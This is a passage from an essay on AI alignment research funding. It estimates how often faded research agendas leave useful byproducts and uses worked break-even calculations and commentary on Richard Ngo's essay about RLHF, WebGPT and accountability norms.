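If steering's fame made shard theory twice as likely to be in the index as an agenda without a byproduct, the lenient estimate falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13, or 8%, and its range becomes 2% to 36%. Counting byproducts that appear later or that the searches missed would raise the rate, by an amount nobody has measured. Accounting for staff shared between agendas would widen the range. A single corrected figure would look more precise than the evidence allows.

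Adding the other faded agendas examined so far would enlarge the count without improving it. MIRI's undisclosed research and the AISafety.com startup have both faded, and MIRI's agent foundations work probably has, which makes four with the sharp-left-turn group. Under the lenient rules, three of the four are unknown, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Under the strict rules, only the undisclosed research is unknown, so the bounds are 0% and 25%. Those narrower bounds are misleading because the three added agendas weren't drawn from a list made in advance. The first two were chosen as examples of silence and failure, and the third because of a famous theorem.

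The cohort is therefore consistent with both an optimist's estimate that a third of faded agendas leave something useful and a sceptic's estimate that one in twenty does.

To estimate a rate of around 20% to within 10 percentage points, a coder would need about 60 independent faded agendas and almost no unknown cases. *Methodology* describes a 2025 list of about 70 agendas. If a fifth of the original list fades each year, 60 will have faded by about 2030, and the strict test of continued use will take at least two more years.

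## Whether byproducts justify funding agendas likely to fail

People who tell byproduct stories are often defending a way of spending money. Spelled out, the argument runs:

- Faded agendas often leave byproducts.
- Without the agendas, nobody would have made those byproducts, or not for years.
- The byproducts are worth more than the tools a funder could have bought directly with the same money.
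- Funders should therefore back ambitious agendas even if the agendas will probably fail.

Each premise is about an amount, so the argument depends on how often, how much sooner and how much more.

### The rate a funder would need

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. In the direct project, a team sets out to build a tool for alignment researchers. It succeeds 40% of the time and the tool is worth 2, in whatever units the funder likes, so the project is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. The alternative is an ambitious agenda. If it leaves a byproduct, the byproduct is worth 5, but other people would have supplied half of that value anyway, so the agenda earns 2.5. On byproducts alone, the agenda matches the direct project when

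byproduct rate × 2.5 = 0.8,

which gives a rate of 32%.

These numbers are invented, and they favor the agenda by making its byproduct worth two and a half times as much as a tool built on purpose. We can't tell from the evidence whether real agendas reach 32%. The most usable range from the 2023 theory cohort was 3% to 53%. With the invented values, an agenda could be worth anywhere from a tenth as much as the direct project to two thirds more.

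The break-even rate is just as sensitive to counterfactual credit.

| Counterfactual share of the byproduct's value | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 16% | 100% |
| 5% | None |

The 30% and 5% rows match the earlier example of a ten-year tool that arrives three years or six months sooner. At 5%, even an agenda certain to leave a byproduct would be worth only 0.25. Activation steering, which shard theory probably advanced by a few months, belongs near the bottom of the table.

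The 40% success rate for direct work may also be inflated by survivorship bias, because people forget tool-building projects that produced nothing, just as they forget agendas that did. If the true rate is 20%, the break-even rate halves to 16%. It also halves if someone else would have supplied half the value of the direct tool. But failed direct projects can leave byproducts too. If one in ten of them leaves something as valuable as an agenda's byproduct, the direct project is worth 0.95 and the break-even rate rises to 38%. Under the original assumptions, an agenda that costs twice as much as the direct project needs a rate of 64%.

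### If the agenda might still succeed

So far the agenda has had no chance of reaching its own goal. Suppose it succeeds with probability *s*, that success is worth 20, and that it can leave a byproduct only if it fails. The break-even rate *p* then comes from

20*s* + (1 − *s*) × 2.5*p* = 0.8.

| Chance that the agenda succeeds | Break-even byproduct rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 2% | 16% |
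| 3% | 8% |
| 4% | 0% |

With a 4% chance of success, the agenda is worth funding without any byproducts. If success were worth 100, a 0.8% chance would be enough. Many people think solving alignment would be worth far more than that, and for them the byproducts hardly matter. But if the direct tool helps some other agenda succeed, a very high value for success makes the tool more valuable too.

The byproduct argument matters most for an agenda whose own prospects have become poor. If its chance of success falls from 4% to 1%, a difference nobody can reliably judge in advance, it goes from needing no byproducts to justify its funding to needing them at a rate of 24%. Its researchers then have a strong incentive to believe in byproducts, whether or not they have evidence for them.

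### A low rate with a few very large payoffs

Defenders of ambitious research can concede that byproducts are rare and still argue that their average value justifies the funding. If one faded agenda in 50 leaves a byproduct worth 100, and half of that value would not have existed without the agenda, the average agenda is worth 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is more than the direct project is worth.

To support this reply, a coder would need many more cases and would have to measure the size of the benefits, which a yes-or-no count doesn't record. If 2% of faded agendas produce a large benefit, there is a 67% chance that a list of 20 includes no such agenda, and a 30% chance that a list of 60 includes none. A list needs 149 agendas to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The lack of a large benefit in a short list is therefore weak evidence against the reply, and a single spectacular case is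 weak evidence for it, because people noticed the case for being spectacular.

The reply also suits funders who can support many agendas better than those who can support only a few. A funder who can afford only ten has an 82% chance of getting no large payoff from any of them.

Large payoffs can also be harmful. RLHF is the obvious candidate. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, uses it to argue that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities, although they had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo isn't confident that the result was bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power.

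Ngo adds some evidence that RLHF mattered. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger, which according to Ngo had learned only from example answers, though Ngo acknowledges that the small model had been trained to suit the raters' tastes. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said he expected RLHF to fail there because it seemed too easy. That suggests at least one rival was in no hurry to develop it.

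A less famous case is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that let a language model browse the web. Ngo remembers John Schulman presenting it as alignment work because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team at the time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This account rests on one person's recollection and a colleague's remark. If it is right, a project that people joined to make models more honest contributed to one of the fastest-growing products ever.

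Harmful byproducts quickly raise the break-even rate. If one byproduct in five does as much damage as each of the others does good, the average counterfactual value falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the break-even rate rises from 32% to 53%. The large-payoff reply is even more vulnerable to harmful byproducts because it relies on so few cases. If half of the very large payoffs are harmful, and as large as the beneficial ones, their average value is zero.

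### Tools that nobody would look for

Another reply is that funders can't fund some tools directly, because nobody knows to ask for them until someone finds them while working on a different problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises a proposal to judge interpretability research by its results on chosen safety tasks. It describes the older approach as a slow bet that really understanding neural networks will be useful "in ways you can't specify in advance".

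If nobody was going to build a tool on purpose, its counterfactual share is close to 100%. In the example, that lowers the break-even rate from 32% to 16%. The rate stays above zero because the funder could still have bought a different tool with the money.

Ngo makes a similar case in his replies to comments. He thinks researchers who only ask whether a method works learn very little from the answer, and would discover much more by studying a method like debate out of curiosity, as Darwin studied beetles. Ngo now works on agent foundations, where practical results are a long way off, so he has a stake in this view.

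The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team disagreed with him in the comments on *What just happened?*. They think researchers should study simple methods first, because otherwise nobody can tell what a complicated one adds. If debate seemed to work, for example, the benefit might come from the human labels rather than the debating. They also think that practical applications are a good way to test which insights are real, and that many interpretability researchers consider their own field full of illusory progress. The comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simple probes fit this view.

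Examples of accidental discoveries can't settle whether byproducts justify funding agendas likely to fail, because they leave out how much work went into each kind of research. Suppose 12 of 30 useful tools came from ambitious agendas that were after something else, and 18 came from people who set out to build them. If the agendas used 600 of the 1,000 researcher-years, they produced one tool per 50 researcher-years, compared with about one per 22 for the direct projects.

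It would also help to know whether anyone had tried and failed to build the same tool directly. Steering vectors are a poor example, because other researchers found them without shard theory. Logical induction is a better example, but it has few known users.

A researcher can also find something useful and decide not to release it. According to another commenter on Ngo's essay, in early 2023 members of the Alignment of Complex Systems Group in Prague discussed making language models more capable by giving them space to write out their thoughts and by building better software around them. They thought this would speed up AI capabilities, so they wrote nothing about it and went back to their theory of agents made up of other agents. The commenter said that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026. They would also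 get no credit in a count of byproducts, even if their restraint was worth more than a tool.

### How the field accounts for its failures

Ngo thinks the alignment field rarely examines its own record. He gives Paul Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective on RLHF but finds it defensive. He says almost none of the field's other influential figures, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the funder Holden Karnofsky, have written retrospectives.

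In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how people can keep a justification regardless of the evidence. Some researchers defended speeding up one part of AI development by arguing that it would use up an "overhang", a stock of easy progress that might otherwise cause a sudden jump later. They assumed that something else, such as the supply of chips, would still limit overall progress. Then other people found reasons to speed up those things too. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", where the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers haven't yet decided to work on. The byproduct argument can work similarly, because people can always say that an agenda with no useful byproducts so far might produce one later.

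The head of Anthropic's oversight team accepted part of the criticism and said that if similar choices had made things worse in the past, that would be a reason to change course. But the team head thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to nil, and argued that AI systems could be doing much more damage than they are and could be reasoning in a form that people can't read. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He declined to attempt a fuller analysis because he doesn't think anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

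The byproduct argument also depends on what would have happened without the agenda. The oversight lead pointed out that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of holding back, so looking back on past choices tends to favour action. Forecasts made at the start of an agenda wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but nobody could adjust them to suit the outcome.

As a remedy, Ngo proposes that people state publicly which beliefs a decision rests on, then either admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong or announce that their reasons have changed. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because no one person is accountable for a group statement.

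Some of his readers doubt that better habits will be enough. The member of the Prague group argued that money and status change what people believe, often without their noticing, so most people won't keep to a norm that requires repeated sacrifice. Ngo answered that he is mainly trying to reach the few who could. *Pragmatisation the way forward* goes further and argues that norms will have little effect unless the field also engages with money and politics. It says that even a flawed regulator has more influence than "a better-normed blog post".

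This last objection is about AI safety as a whole, but it also applies to record-keeping. Researchers whose agenda is failing have little to gain from documenting the failure. A funder can change that by making this documentation a condition of the grant.

### Records that would settle the matter

Before receiving funding, the researchers would write the first record, a page stating their route to safety and the steps it depends on. They would list any expected byproducts separately, so that a coder could later tell a byproduct from a planned step. For each byproduct, they would give a probability, a likely user, and a guess at who else might make it and when. That guess would be rough, but less biased than one made after the tool became famous.

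Researchers can estimate the chance that their agenda will produce a useful byproduct, even if they can't yet name it. If the estimate is 20% for each of 50 agendas, about 10 should produce one. If only three do, funders will know to discount such estimates.

Some ideas are too risky to publish even as forecasts. One commenter on Ngo's essay suggested writing them up privately and posting a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that the writer could later prove what it contained. Another had considered this but decided that writing up an idea well enough to prove anything took too much work. A confidential note to the funder would be easier, though outsiders couldn't check it.

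The page should also include a stopping condition, such as ending the project if the method still doesn't beat a simple alternative after 18 months. Turner and Kurzeja stopped their steering project at Google DeepMind for roughly that reason. An automatic stop could end slow research that was about to work, so the condition might only require the researchers to explain publicly why they are continuing. Writing the reasons down would also help newcomers. A commenter on *What just happened?* thinks many junior researchers wasted time copying work on AI control (keeping even a misaligned model from doing harm) because they didn't understand why the original researchers had chosen it. The commenter partly blames small grants and training programmes that pushed them to start building within days.

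Each year, someone could publish a list of the agendas that had ended, giving for each the date, the reason, anything it left behind and a person to contact. The list should distinguish agendas whose idea failed from those that lacked money or whose leader moved on. A list of 70 agendas might lose about 14 in a year, so two hours of work on each would take about 28 hours.

New grants would take years to produce results, but funders could get an answer sooner from old grant applications, which show what researchers expected before anyone knew the outcome.

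The closer the true rate is to the break-even rate, the more cases a funder needs. Suppose 20 independent agendas have faded, every outcome is known, and the funder accepts the values in the original example. If two or fewer left a byproduct, the 95% interval lies entirely below 32%, and byproducts alone don't justify the spending. If 11 or more did, the interval lies entirely above 32%. If three to ten did, the funder can't tell until more agendas have ended.
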